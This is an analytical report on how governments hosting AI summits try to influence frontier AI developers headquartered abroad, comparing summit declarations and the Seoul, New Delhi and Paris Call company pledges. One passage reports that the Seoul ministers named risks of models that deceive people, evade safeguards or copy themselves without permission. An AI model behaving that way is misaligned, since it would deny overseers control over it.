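# How far a host country's government can influence frontier AI developers based abroad

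## Host governments, home governments and the AI summits

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model with capabilities at or near the most advanced available at the time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds such models. Nearly all the leading frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States or China. Most of the governments that have gathered these companies at international meetings since November 2023 and asked them for safety promises are in other countries, namely the United Kingdom, South Korea, France and India, and Switzerland is due to follow in 2027. These are host governments. A developer's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters and main legal duties.

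The difference between host and home governments matters because people in a host country use the models and bear some of the risk from them, while people in another country make most of the decisions. In November 2026 six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety that President Emmanuel Macron of France had promoted. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) states that frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact" and that no state or company can manage all the risks alone.

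Host governments also want access to the developers' models, and a government that fears losing a model is poorly placed to threaten to ban it. In June 2026 a US order cut foreigners off from two models made by the American company Anthropic. Zach Meyers of the Brussels think tank CERRE told Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, that Europe, Canada and others could end up "in an extremely vulnerable position" if they lost advanced models. Within days the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, were discussing a "trusted partners" scheme. It could let chosen countries or companies use the restricted models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

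### Where the developers are

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in the United States. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, lists 50 notable new models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea and one each from the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Hong Kong. OpenAI released 19 of them, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The research group Epoch AI, which keeps the underlying list, picks models by hand for reasons such as technical advance or heavy citation, so "notable" is a broader category than "frontier".

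Computing power is even more concentrated in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up there since 2022, and about 10% in China. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world total at the end of 2025.

Even if a host government could change the conduct of every American developer, it would still have to deal with Chinese developers, which are not far behind on at least one measure. The Chinese company Z.ai makes the strongest open-weight model (one whose trained files anyone can download) for cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in October 2026 this model matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

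Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, that because so few countries produce frontier systems, "there isn't any forcing function to coordinate any global conversation", and the producers have little need for the rest of the world's views. But a country without a frontier developer may still have customers, money, land and skilled staff that the companies want. Many AI companies announced deals with Indian firms at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, where Leicht made the remark. Whether such resources and deals give a country leverage (the ability to change a company's conduct by penalizing or rewarding its choices) depends on how much the company would lose by giving them up.

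"Host" and "home" describe a government's relation to a particular company. France is a host to OpenAI and the home of Mistral, a smaller developer. South Korea hosted the 2024 summit and has its own model developers. When a host signs up its own companies alongside American ones, only the American signatures are evidence of its influence abroad.

### What a government can reach

International lawyers distinguish the power to make a rule from the power to enforce it. A state may often make rules about foreign conduct that has effects at home, but it may not send its officials into another country to enforce them without that country's consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated this limit in the *Lotus* case of 1927.

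Most of what matters for controlling a frontier developer is in its home country. The headquarters, the executives and most of the senior researchers are there. The model's weights, the files of numbers that training produces and the model needs to run, are usually there too. Training runs, which can occupy large data centres for months, also mostly take place there. The home government can inspect these things, summon the people in charge and order them to stop, so far as its own law allows.

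A host government has power over what a foreign AI company does, sells or owns on its territory. That may include a local subsidiary, an office and its staff, a data centre, a contract with a ministry, and the company's service to local customers. Suppose a company trains a model in Texas and offers it in France. France could order the company to stop the French service or fine its French subsidiary. It could also pass a law that made testing a condition of sale in France, which would give the company a reason to change what it does in Texas. But France could not halt the training run in Texas, and if the company gave up its French customers, France would have little left to act on.

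A home government can go much further than a host government. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred all non-Americans, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most advanced models. Chan reported that the company complied by suspending access for every customer, Americans included. According to Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, the suspension was worldwide and came without advance notice. No host government has a comparable power. If France had banned the same two models, only people in France would have lost access, so much of the harm would have fallen on them.

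Google DeepMind is an awkward case because its main laboratory is in London but its parent company is American. British officials can enforce British law against the London company, its premises and its staff, which is far more than France can do to OpenAI. But the parent can give the London company orders, controls its budget, and can decide where a model is trained, where its weights are stored and when it goes on sale. The US government can in turn give orders to the parent.

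People tend to count DeepMind as American. Stanford HAI lists its work under Google in its tally of organisations. Among the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit at Evian in June 2026, Chan grouped DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and listed a much smaller company, Synthesia, as the British laboratory. The United Kingdom is best seen as a host with some of a home government's powers over DeepMind. How much influence those powers give it depends partly on how easily Google could move DeepMind's work elsewhere.

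### The meetings

The main series of AI summits has had four meetings so far, at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, according to *From New Delhi to Geneva*, a statement by the Swiss ambassador Schneider. The fifth will be in Geneva. France also brought company chiefs and political leaders together twice in 2026 outside the series, at Evian and for the Paris Call.

| Date | Place | Host | Main product |
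|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | A joint declaration, plans to test models before release, and a British AI Safety Institute |
| May 2024 | Seoul | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of company pledges |
| February 2025 | Paris | France, with India | A declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, without US or British signatures |
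| February 2026 | New Delhi | India | A declaration, and voluntary company commitments on usage data and languages |
| June 2026 | Evian (G7) | France | An agreement to build a platform for cooperation among democracies |
| November 2026 | Paris (Paris Call) | France | A safety declaration with six governments and ten companies as signatories |
| 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Geneva | Switzerland | None yet; the theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust" |

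The Bletchley Park summit set the pattern of a country outside the two AI powers calling the companies to a meeting about severe risks. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, wrote just afterwards that the British had achieved a "major diplomatic breakthrough", with 28 governments taking part, including China. This is a participant's assessment, since Cuéllar was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, whose staff had helped to prepare parts of the summit.

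The summit series had changed character by the time it reached New Delhi. Perrigo found that the Indian summit, like the one in Paris before it, was as much a trade fair and an advertisement for the host as a place for diplomacy. The companies' commitments there covered sharing data on how people use AI and improving AI's performance in under-represented languages. China was almost entirely absent, and the White House official Michael Kratsios told the summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI.

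At Evian, the company chiefs took part in the leaders' talks. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, described them as "quasi-diplomatic players", almost level with heads of government. The meeting was a working lunch of about 110 minutes, attended by the G7 leaders, several guest governments and the heads of twelve companies, according to *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026), the French president listed nine unanimous statements from the summit, on subjects from cancer to drug trafficking, but none on frontier AI. On that subject, he reported an agreement to keep working towards common standards among democracies, with a ministers' meeting in September.

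The Paris Call followed five months later. Its ten company signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The heads of Google DeepMind and Meta had both joined Macron in Evian. Six of the ten companies were the smaller national laboratories from France, Canada, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom that had also been at Evian. The United States did not sign, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion.

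The AI summits will continue in Geneva in 2027 and, according to Swissinfo, in the United Arab Emirates in 2028. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) sets out two priorities, prosperity from AI and its safe use, in a framework that the Swiss have deliberately left open to new developments.

### Words, release and development

A host government might change what a company says, what it does when it releases a model, or what it does while developing one. A change in what a company says is easily mistaken for a change in its conduct.

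A host government can influence what a company says by asking it to sign a declaration, make a pledge (a public promise to a government that no law enforces) or publish a safety framework. A safety framework is a company's policy on which severe risks it tests for, what level of risk it will not accept and what it does when a model reaches that level. Anyone can check the result by reading it. But a new document is weak evidence of influence, because the company may have been planning it anyway or may go on behaving as before.

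Release covers the decisions about whether a model goes out, when, to whom, after what tests and with what safeguards. A host government has some influence over these decisions, because a company that wants local customers has to do something on the host's territory. Outsiders can also see much of a release, including the day a model became available and in which countries. The form of release matters a good deal. Of the 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's data for 2025, 45 came out through an API, which lets customers send requests to the developer's computers without ever holding the weights. The developer can later withdraw such a model or switch it off in one country. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, neither the company nor any government can recall the copies.

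Development covers everything before release: how large a model to train and on what data, when to pause and test for dangerous abilities, how to protect the weights from theft, how staff may use the model inside the company, and whether to stop. Safety promises are often most valuable at this stage, because some harms, such as the theft of a dangerous model, could happen before any release. The host government also has the least power at this stage, because the work happens mostly in the home country and the company does not need the host's permission for any of it.

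Development is also the hardest to observe. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model), training data size or training time for several of their most resource-intensive models. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 models of 2025. Epoch AI has to estimate the computing power used to train many models from the hardware, how the developer used it, or how well the finished model performs.

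A company might promise a host government that it will stop training a model if the model becomes able to help with a biological attack. The host can read the promise, and its experts may get to test the finished model. But if the company saw signs of this ability during training and continued, the host would probably never know unless someone inside the company spoke up or the home government told it. So a host mostly has to influence development indirectly, by setting conditions for release that a company can meet only by training, testing or keeping records differently from the start.

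### The routes of influence

Some of the ways in which a host can try to do this need no law. The Global Network Initiative's *Diffuse and Informal Interventions in AI Development*, from an alliance of technology companies, human-rights groups, academics and investors, describes several of them, among them hosting forums, securing voluntary commitments and threatening regulation. Together with the formal powers, the main routes are these:

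- A host can use a summit's agenda, guest list and draft declaration to settle which risks governments and companies discuss, and how ambitious a result they aim for.
- It can ask companies for pledges, to which journalists, researchers and other governments can later hold them.
- It can offer pre-release testing by an AI security institute, a state body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, as the United Kingdom arranged with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.
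- It can pass a market-access rule, a law that a foreign company must obey in order to sell or offer its product in the country.
- It can offer or withhold investment, sites for data centres and government contracts.
- It can criticise a company in public, or warn of laws to come, so that refusing costs the company some of its reputation.
- It can try to persuade a developer's home government to use its own, much greater powers, including export controls, or at least not to punish the host for regulating.
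- It can join with other governments, so that a company faces one demand from a large group of countries and risks losing more than a single market if it refuses.

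## How a host sets a summit's ambition

The AI summits have no charter, permanent staff or fixed membership. Each host decides the agenda, the guest list and the text proposed to the governments that attend. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) observed in a policy memo, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, that the focus of each summit had largely followed the host country's priorities.

A declaration signed by governments publicly records what they think developers should do, though it doesn't bind any company. A host that wants something from a developer is in a stronger position if thirty governments have already endorsed the idea.

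### The subject and the guest list

The British government gave the Bletchley Park meeting the narrowest subject in the series, the safety of frontier models. Few companies build such models, so the British knew whom to invite and what to ask them. But Velasco and colleagues warned that a summit on safety alone can seem too focused on dangers and neglect the benefits that many countries want from AI.

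Later hosts widened the subject. In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK Government, 2024), leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". France dropped "safety" from the title, calling its event the AI Action Summit, and added subjects such as jobs, culture and energy. India's AI Impact Summit had the tagline "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". A wide subject gives more countries a reason to come. Velasco and colleagues thought it could also bring in many more technology companies, along with disputes over issues such as social media regulation. A host with a particular request for OpenAI or Anthropic then has to fit it in among many other topics.

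The British also kept the meeting small, capping attendance at 100 people representing 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. They invited China for the first day, when 28 countries and the European Union signed the declaration. On the second day, ten countries and the EU met the leaders of ten companies and laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Neither China nor any Chinese company was in that group. This arrangement got China's signature on a general text and kept the talks about testing among allies, but it meant that nobody could ask a Chinese developer for anything on the second day.

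France instead held a large summit, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. CSIS judged that this made consensus much harder but helped France to attract investors. Companies' safety policies were peripheral to the event. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that participating organisations had hastily arranged sessions on these policies in hotels around Paris.

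### Drafting before the day

Diplomats and experts usually spend weeks on the final document of an international conference. As Worldcrunch explained in an analysis of the Paris summit, they leave only a few disputed, "bracketed" passages for the summit itself.

The UK had a finished text on the summit's opening day, 1 November, and announced the agreement while the talks were still going on (UK Government, 2023). A minister told the UK Parliament that the government had also used the run-up to the summit to encourage leading developers to publish their safety policies.

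France and its co-chair, India, started even earlier. Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations that met for seven months before the Paris summit. Its job was to find points of agreement and map the field of AI governance.

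The summit's main statement was nearly complete before the delegates arrived. On 7 February 2025, three days before the opening, officials in Brussels circulated the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). This draft was already written in the past tense, with "XX" for the number of countries that "gathered in Paris". The final version is almost identical. One of the few changes replaced a sentence in which the participants had "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance with a vaguer one in which they took note of discussions in other forums.

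Early drafting protects a host from a public failure to agree, but a minister who arrives with an objection can do little except sign or decline to sign. Companies, too, need to influence the text during the preparation, and the seven in the working group had months to do so. A host that first asks for something when the chief executives arrive is probably too late.

### What the next host inherits

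In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers at the AI Seoul Summit planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

France and India had both signed that plan, but the final statement of the AI Action Summit (2025), which they co-chaired, does not mention thresholds. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the "voluntary commitments launched there", but did not discuss those commitments further.

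Leaving a hard question to the next summit lets governments agree on something now, but nobody can make the next host take it up. A host can also put the summit series at risk. CSIS reported that after the Paris summit, some European officials were considering asking for an end to the series because they had seen few tangible results.

### Four declarations compared

The Bletchley text is in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). For New Delhi, the table follows Global Government Forum's account, *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

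| | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul 2024 (ministers) | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Deliberate misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; disinformation | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Harm to "information integrity"; digital divides; market concentration | No specific danger among the reported themes, which include trustworthiness |
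| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 89 countries and the EU |
| Firmest promise | To support an international network of research on frontier AI safety | To work out thresholds for severe risk, with proposals before the next summit | A platform for public-interest AI and a network of observatories on jobs | Closer international cooperation on seven themes |
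| Who refused or was missing | None of the invited governments | Brazil, China and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, were missing | The United States and the United Kingdom refused | No G7 member |

The number of Paris signatories depends on the date of the count. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the Élysée thought more countries might sign in the hours after the event, and Climate Action later counted 61 countries, plus the two regional bodies.

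The ministers at Seoul were the most specific about danger, describing models that might deceive people, get around safeguards or copy themselves without human permission. But they promised only to work on proposals "for consideration". They also recognised a role in promoting outside evaluation of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions". Most of the leading models were developed in the United States, so this wording gave South Korea and the other hosts no part in testing them.

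The declarations also differ in the responsibilities they place on developers. At Bletchley, governments wrote that companies building frontier AI had a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through testing, and encouraged openness about plans to measure and reduce harmful capabilities. The ministers at Seoul repeated the point about responsibility. In Paris, the signatories said AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy, but they assigned no specific task to the companies that build the most capable models. A French official pressing OpenAI on testing in 2025 would have found more support in the Bletchley declaration than in the Paris one.

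### Why the United States and the United Kingdom refused in Paris

The United States did not explain its refusal at the time, according to Pineau and colleagues. CSIS wrote that the Americans reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks earlier, and Vice President JD Vance set out the new administration's view at the summit. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", he told the delegates, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *JD Vance praises AI as ‘most promising’ technology seen ‘in generations’*. He also warned that too much regulation could kill the industry.

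France and the United States may have bargained over the statement beforehand. Ó hÉigeartaigh's RUSI commentary relayed a report in the *Times* that the United States had set conditions that the statement not refer to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. If this is right, France met one of the three conditions. The final text contains nothing on existential risk, but it has a passage on AI and energy and refers several times to UN bodies and agreements.

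The British complaint was nearly the reverse. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes a government spokesperson as saying that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address harder questions of national security. The draft circulated in Brussels carried a footnote limiting it to civil uses of AI, which supports the complaint about security. Within days of the summit, the United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which suggests that the concern was more than an excuse.

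Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was less convinced, telling the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied following the Trump administration and pointed out that it had signed other agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity. But the trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal, partly because it meant Britain could still work closely with American partners. The public evidence does not show how much this mattered to ministers.

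For a host interested in frontier developers, the missing signatures of the United States and the United Kingdom were a serious loss, because the United States is the main home government and the United Kingdom has some powers over Google DeepMind. France did get the signature of China, the home government of the main Chinese developers. Still, the 58 countries on the published list could do less about most of the leading models than the United States and the United Kingdom could.

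### How New Delhi got the signatures

A year later, India obtained the signatures of the United States and the United Kingdom, which France had not. Perrigo reported that India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters during the summit to expect at least 70 signatories. In the end, 89 countries and the EU signed.

India built the declaration around seven themes, which it called "chakras", including skills, wider access to AI, science, economic growth, and trustworthy and energy-efficient systems. The Indian ministry responsible described the declaration as a consensus on using AI "for economic growth and social good" and stressed respect for national sovereignty. American officials endorsed it in the same week that Kratsios rejected global governance. They evidently saw no contradiction, probably because it required no concessions from them.

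Leaving safety out of a summit declaration doesn't guarantee that the United States will sign it. The Paris declaration had little about frontier safety, and the United States refused to sign. India's themes of access, social empowerment and energy efficiency are also close to the Paris language that reportedly annoyed Washington. The United States may have signed India's declaration because of its exact wording, or because it had its own reasons for wanting to please India.

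India gained the widest agreement in the series and a diplomatic success. But the declaration is hard to use for someone who wants to change how a company tests its models. Perrigo noted that the companies' separate commitments in New Delhi, on usage data and languages, made no overt mention of the earlier summits' efforts on AI risk.

### Does breadth weaken content?

Hosts appear to have given up specific content to get more signatures. The governments at Bletchley and the ministers at Seoul named particular dangers, while the much larger groups in Paris and New Delhi endorsed general aims. This may be because each additional government can ask for a sentence to be removed, and a host that wants many signatories has reason to agree. Velasco and colleagues listed "watered-down outcomes" among the risks of opening a summit to every country.

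But the ambition of a summit text depends less on the number of signatories than it seems to. The smallest group, the ten countries and the EU whose leaders signed the Seoul Declaration, named no specific severe risk. A day later, 27 countries and the EU named several. Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, none of which has a frontier developer, accepted a reference to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" at Bletchley. In Paris, the draft already contained little about frontier risks when the number of countries was still blank. If the *Times* report is accurate, the pressure to leave out existential risk came from the United States, which had signed at Bletchley.

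The host's choice of subject, the size of the meeting and the American administration all changed between the Seoul and Paris summits, and four summits are too few to separate their effects. The details suggest that the subject and the administration mattered more than the size. A host could probably get many countries to sign a firm paragraph on severe risks if it wanted one and the United States did not object.

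Hosts answer the charge of weakness by saying that a wider agenda serves countries Bletchley left out. President Macron and his AI envoy, Anne Bouverot, opened the Paris summit by stressing inclusivity and consensus, according to New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025). Three African countries signed the Bletchley declaration, and seven signed the Paris one. In New Delhi, Vaishnaw spoke of making AI accessible to all. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI auditing company Humane Intelligence, told Perrigo that no credible Western summit would have had India's tagline, and that she liked the idea of being able to talk seriously about happiness and welfare.

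This answer is fair but incomplete. A country with few computers and no AI laboratory of its own can benefit a good deal from training, cheap access and models that work in its languages. It can do very little with an agreed threshold for a model being developed in California, though a dangerous model could harm its people too. Some delegates doubted that India's broad agenda had achieved even its own aims. The lawyer Mishi Choudhary complained to Perrigo that the summit had yet to address job losses, electricity supply or AI's effects on artists.

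Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the wider issues were important but wanted them dealt with elsewhere. The UN, the OECD and other bodies were already working on them, and he expected a summit that combined them with extreme risks to produce weak results on both. He also thought a narrow process stood a better chance with Washington, because it would not require broad regulation across society. Since then, the UN has opened its own Global Dialogue on AI governance, so an AI summit no longer has to be the place where every country can be heard. The Dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, brought together several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

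### A summit with two tracks

In January 2025, just before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues proposed a way to have both kinds of meeting. The group included Henry de Zoete, who had led the British work on Bletchley, and two Google DeepMind employees.

Track 1 would deal only with the governance of advanced AI. A country could qualify through its AI capabilities, its legal authority over leading developers, its expert talent or its regulation. By these criteria, the memo named sixteen likely members: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. These are the members of the group from the second day at Bletchley plus five additions, the most important being China. Leading companies would also take part, perhaps as observers.

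Track 2 would cover the use of AI in the public interest. The host would set its agenda and invite a much broader set of countries, some of which Track 1 members could propose. Any political declaration would come mainly from Track 1.

The memo also proposed ways to keep the work going from one year to the next. A committee of Track 1 members would maintain a multi-year plan, and a small permanent team would keep the records. The previous, current and next hosts would work together as a "troika". Track 1 members would choose each host from among themselves two years in advance.

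Under this plan, the committee would have been responsible for the thresholds from Seoul and could have kept them on the agenda while France ran a large second track on jobs, culture and energy. The chief executives would have known which meeting to prepare for. A host could still hold a trade fair without taking time set aside for severe risks.

The plan would not change what the major powers want. A standing committee cannot make the United States discuss global rules that it rejects, and the Chinese and American members might block each other. Even under the memo, hosts would keep "final authority over their summit's deliverables", so a determined host could still drop an awkward subject. Membership of Track 1 would give a government no new power over a company. If Anthropic declined a request from the sixteen members, they could rely only on their existing laws and markets.

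The memo also recommended neutral venues, because they make it easier for the major AI powers to attend, but it reserved hosting for Track 1 countries. These recommendations conflict in the case of Switzerland, which is neutral and will host the next summit but is not one of the sixteen Track 1 countries.

### Geneva 2027

On 12 August 2026, the Swiss government, the Federal Council, set the direction of the 2027 Geneva AI summit. The summit's motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its first priority is AI as a source of innovation, well-being and social progress, and its second is the conditions for developing and using AI reliably and responsibly, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

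These subjects slightly resemble the two tracks but do not have separate memberships. The second is broad enough to include a request to frontier developers, for instance on testing before release, but it could also consist entirely of talks on privacy and disinformation. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti said in July that Switzerland wanted to emphasise everyone's participation in AI, including that of developing countries, and that governance should be "operational". La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) appeared alongside a link to an earlier story whose headline described Switzerland as favouring minimal governance of AI at the summit. Switzerland could still make a firm request to companies, but no Swiss announcement so far contains one.

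The Swiss government expects organising the summit to cost nearly six million francs. That budget would cover little testing of models or later checking of what companies had done, so Switzerland would need other funds, or other countries' institutes, for any promise that required such work.

Sponsors may contribute, but the Federal Council has ruled that they must have no influence on the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political results. The rule matters most if AI companies are among the sponsors, since a host that depends on a developer's money is in a weak position to ask that developer for a concession. Companies can still shape a summit in other ways. A chief executive can refuse to attend unless the draft changes, and companies can argue for softer wording in a working group, as any participant may.

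The Federal Council appointed Fabiola Gianotti to carry out the plans. She directed CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. Her tasks include helping to define the summit's themes, bringing in high-ranking participants and advancing initiatives that come out of it. Because she ran a scientific organisation belonging to many governments, she may be well suited to finding technical questions on which rivals can agree. But she will have no legal power over the companies and will depend on what ministers are willing to ask of them.

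The timetable is already tight. The working group for the Paris summit needed seven months, and a similar Swiss group would have had to start in November 2026 to have the same amount of time before the June summit.

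## How company pledges are negotiated and worded

Host governments have obtained written promises from leading developers three times since 2024: the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. All three were voluntary. Home governments also obtain pledges, such as the "morally binding" accord reported in Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026).

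### Why a company signs

A company has reason to sign a pledge when the benefits of signing, plus the embarrassment of refusing, outweigh the burden of the changes the pledge would require. A host government that cannot threaten the company can make signing more attractive or weaken the wording until the pledge requires little change.

One benefit of signing a pledge is reputation. A signature is easy to report, and few people read the pledge itself. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that people paid almost no attention to what was in the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, or to whether the companies followed them. According to the post, the usual view was that these three had safety plans and other companies didn't. Any other developer could gain the same standing by signing.

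Summits also give company chiefs time with heads of government. On 19 February 2026, the day India announced its pledge, Prime Minister Narendra Modi chaired a round table of chief executives, according to *The Big Picture* (2026), an account of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group. Modi also posed for a photograph with the company leaders just after the announcement, as Kumar reported in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (2026). Anthropic was opening an office in Bengaluru, and India had become its second-largest market, according to Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). A company in that position would be reluctant to refuse a modest request from an Indian minister. But the chief executives would probably have come to New Delhi without a pledge, so access alone is unlikely to explain why the companies signed.

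A company may also sign a pledge to influence later rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve companies' frameworks, notes that legislation now draws on these documents. A developer that writes its framework early can hope that lawmakers will adopt its categories. It may also hope that a pledge will make a law seem less urgent. Computer Weekly asked the British government when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and called them "a historic first" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

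A company also risks less by testing carefully if its rivals promise to test too. Safety testing takes time and money, and a company that tests thoroughly while its competitors hurry may lose customers to them. The list in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* shows that the sixteen original Seoul signatories came from six countries. They included the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai.

This reassurance is limited because a rival can sign and then set itself a low standard, or stay out, as Alibaba has done with the Seoul pledge.

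Finally, a company can easily promise what it already does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had safety plans before Seoul, so they could sign without starting from nothing. In New Delhi, where companies promised to test their models better in neglected languages, Anthropic announced work on locally relevant tests with the Indian organisations Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI. A company that wants to sell to speakers of Hindi or Tamil needs such tests anyway. These are good reasons to sign, but they make a signature alone poor evidence that the host changed what the company does.

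### What refusing costs

The main consequence for a company that refuses to sign a pledge is bad publicity. Stanciuc reported in a single article that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had signed the Paris Call and that Google and Meta had not. The comparison is awkward for Google, which competes with all three signatories, but less so because Meta, the United States and China hadn't signed either.

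Refusing a pledge can be riskier for a company that depends on the host government for money. CeRAI, an Indian research centre on responsible AI, has suggested that India make self-regulatory frameworks a condition for public contracts and for funding under the IndiaAI mission, a government programme. Under such a rule, a small Indian developer like Soket would have far more to lose by refusing than Google would. This is only a proposal, though, and the New Delhi pledge was voluntary.

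A company that does not sign may also lose some influence over what follows. The Paris signatories intend to build a common framework for testing models, and OpenAI and Anthropic will be able to argue for methods that suit them. But Google, which did not sign, has plenty of other ways to reach governments and could still take part in technical work. A large American developer seems to lose little by refusing a host government's request.

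### Seoul: a deadline and a promise to stop

The Seoul pledge, published on 21 May 2024, is the most precise of the three. The full text is in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris almost nine months later, on 10 February 2025. Anyone could check that day whether a framework existed.

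They also promised that the framework would follow a particular procedure. Each company would:

1. assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them, and explain how it chose them, with specific examples;
3. describe the safeguards that would keep risks below the thresholds, including security for the weights of unreleased models;
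4. set out what it would do if a model reached a threshold, and continue only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below it;
5. in the extreme case, where no safeguard was enough, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Step 5 is the strongest promise in any of the three pledges because it covers development as well as release and sets out what a company should do when safety and business conflict. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, particularly welcomed the companies' commitment to halt their models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

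The company controls every judgment on which its promise depends. Suppose a developer sets its threshold for unacceptable risk at a model that gives a beginner substantial help in making a known biological weapon. If tests show that a new model gives such help, the developer can add a filter that blocks most dangerous questions, estimate that the remaining risk is acceptable, and release the model. It has then followed its procedure, even if outside experts think the filter is easy to get around. A competitor could choose a different threshold, such as help for trained scientists.

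The companies promised to define thresholds "with input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". They didn't promise to use the same thresholds or to obtain anyone's agreement, so Infosecurity Magazine's description of the thresholds as "agreed-upon" makes the pledge sound firmer than it is. According to a footnote, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a framework that only states good intentions would not meet the pledge.

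Two host governments obtained the pledge, but it names the companies' home governments as an example of the "trusted actors" with whom the companies agreed to share details too sensitive to publish. None of the sixteen companies had its headquarters in the United Kingdom, and only Naver and Samsung had theirs in South Korea. So the British co-hosts had no special claim to confidential information from any signatory, though they could read the published frameworks and ask for more.

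Several other clauses gave the companies room to move:

- Their approaches "may evolve in the future", provided that they publish updates with their reasons.
- They can withhold information about how they carry out the pledge if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit for society.
- They must explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks and checking compliance, but only "if at all". A company can meet this duty by reporting that no outsider takes part.

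Some of this flexibility was sensible. In 2024 nobody had a settled method for measuring whether a model could help with a biological attack, and a threshold fixed that spring might soon have been useless. A company that weakens its framework also has to explain why in public, and critics can challenge its explanation. But the same clause allows a company to remove a promise just as it becomes hard to keep.

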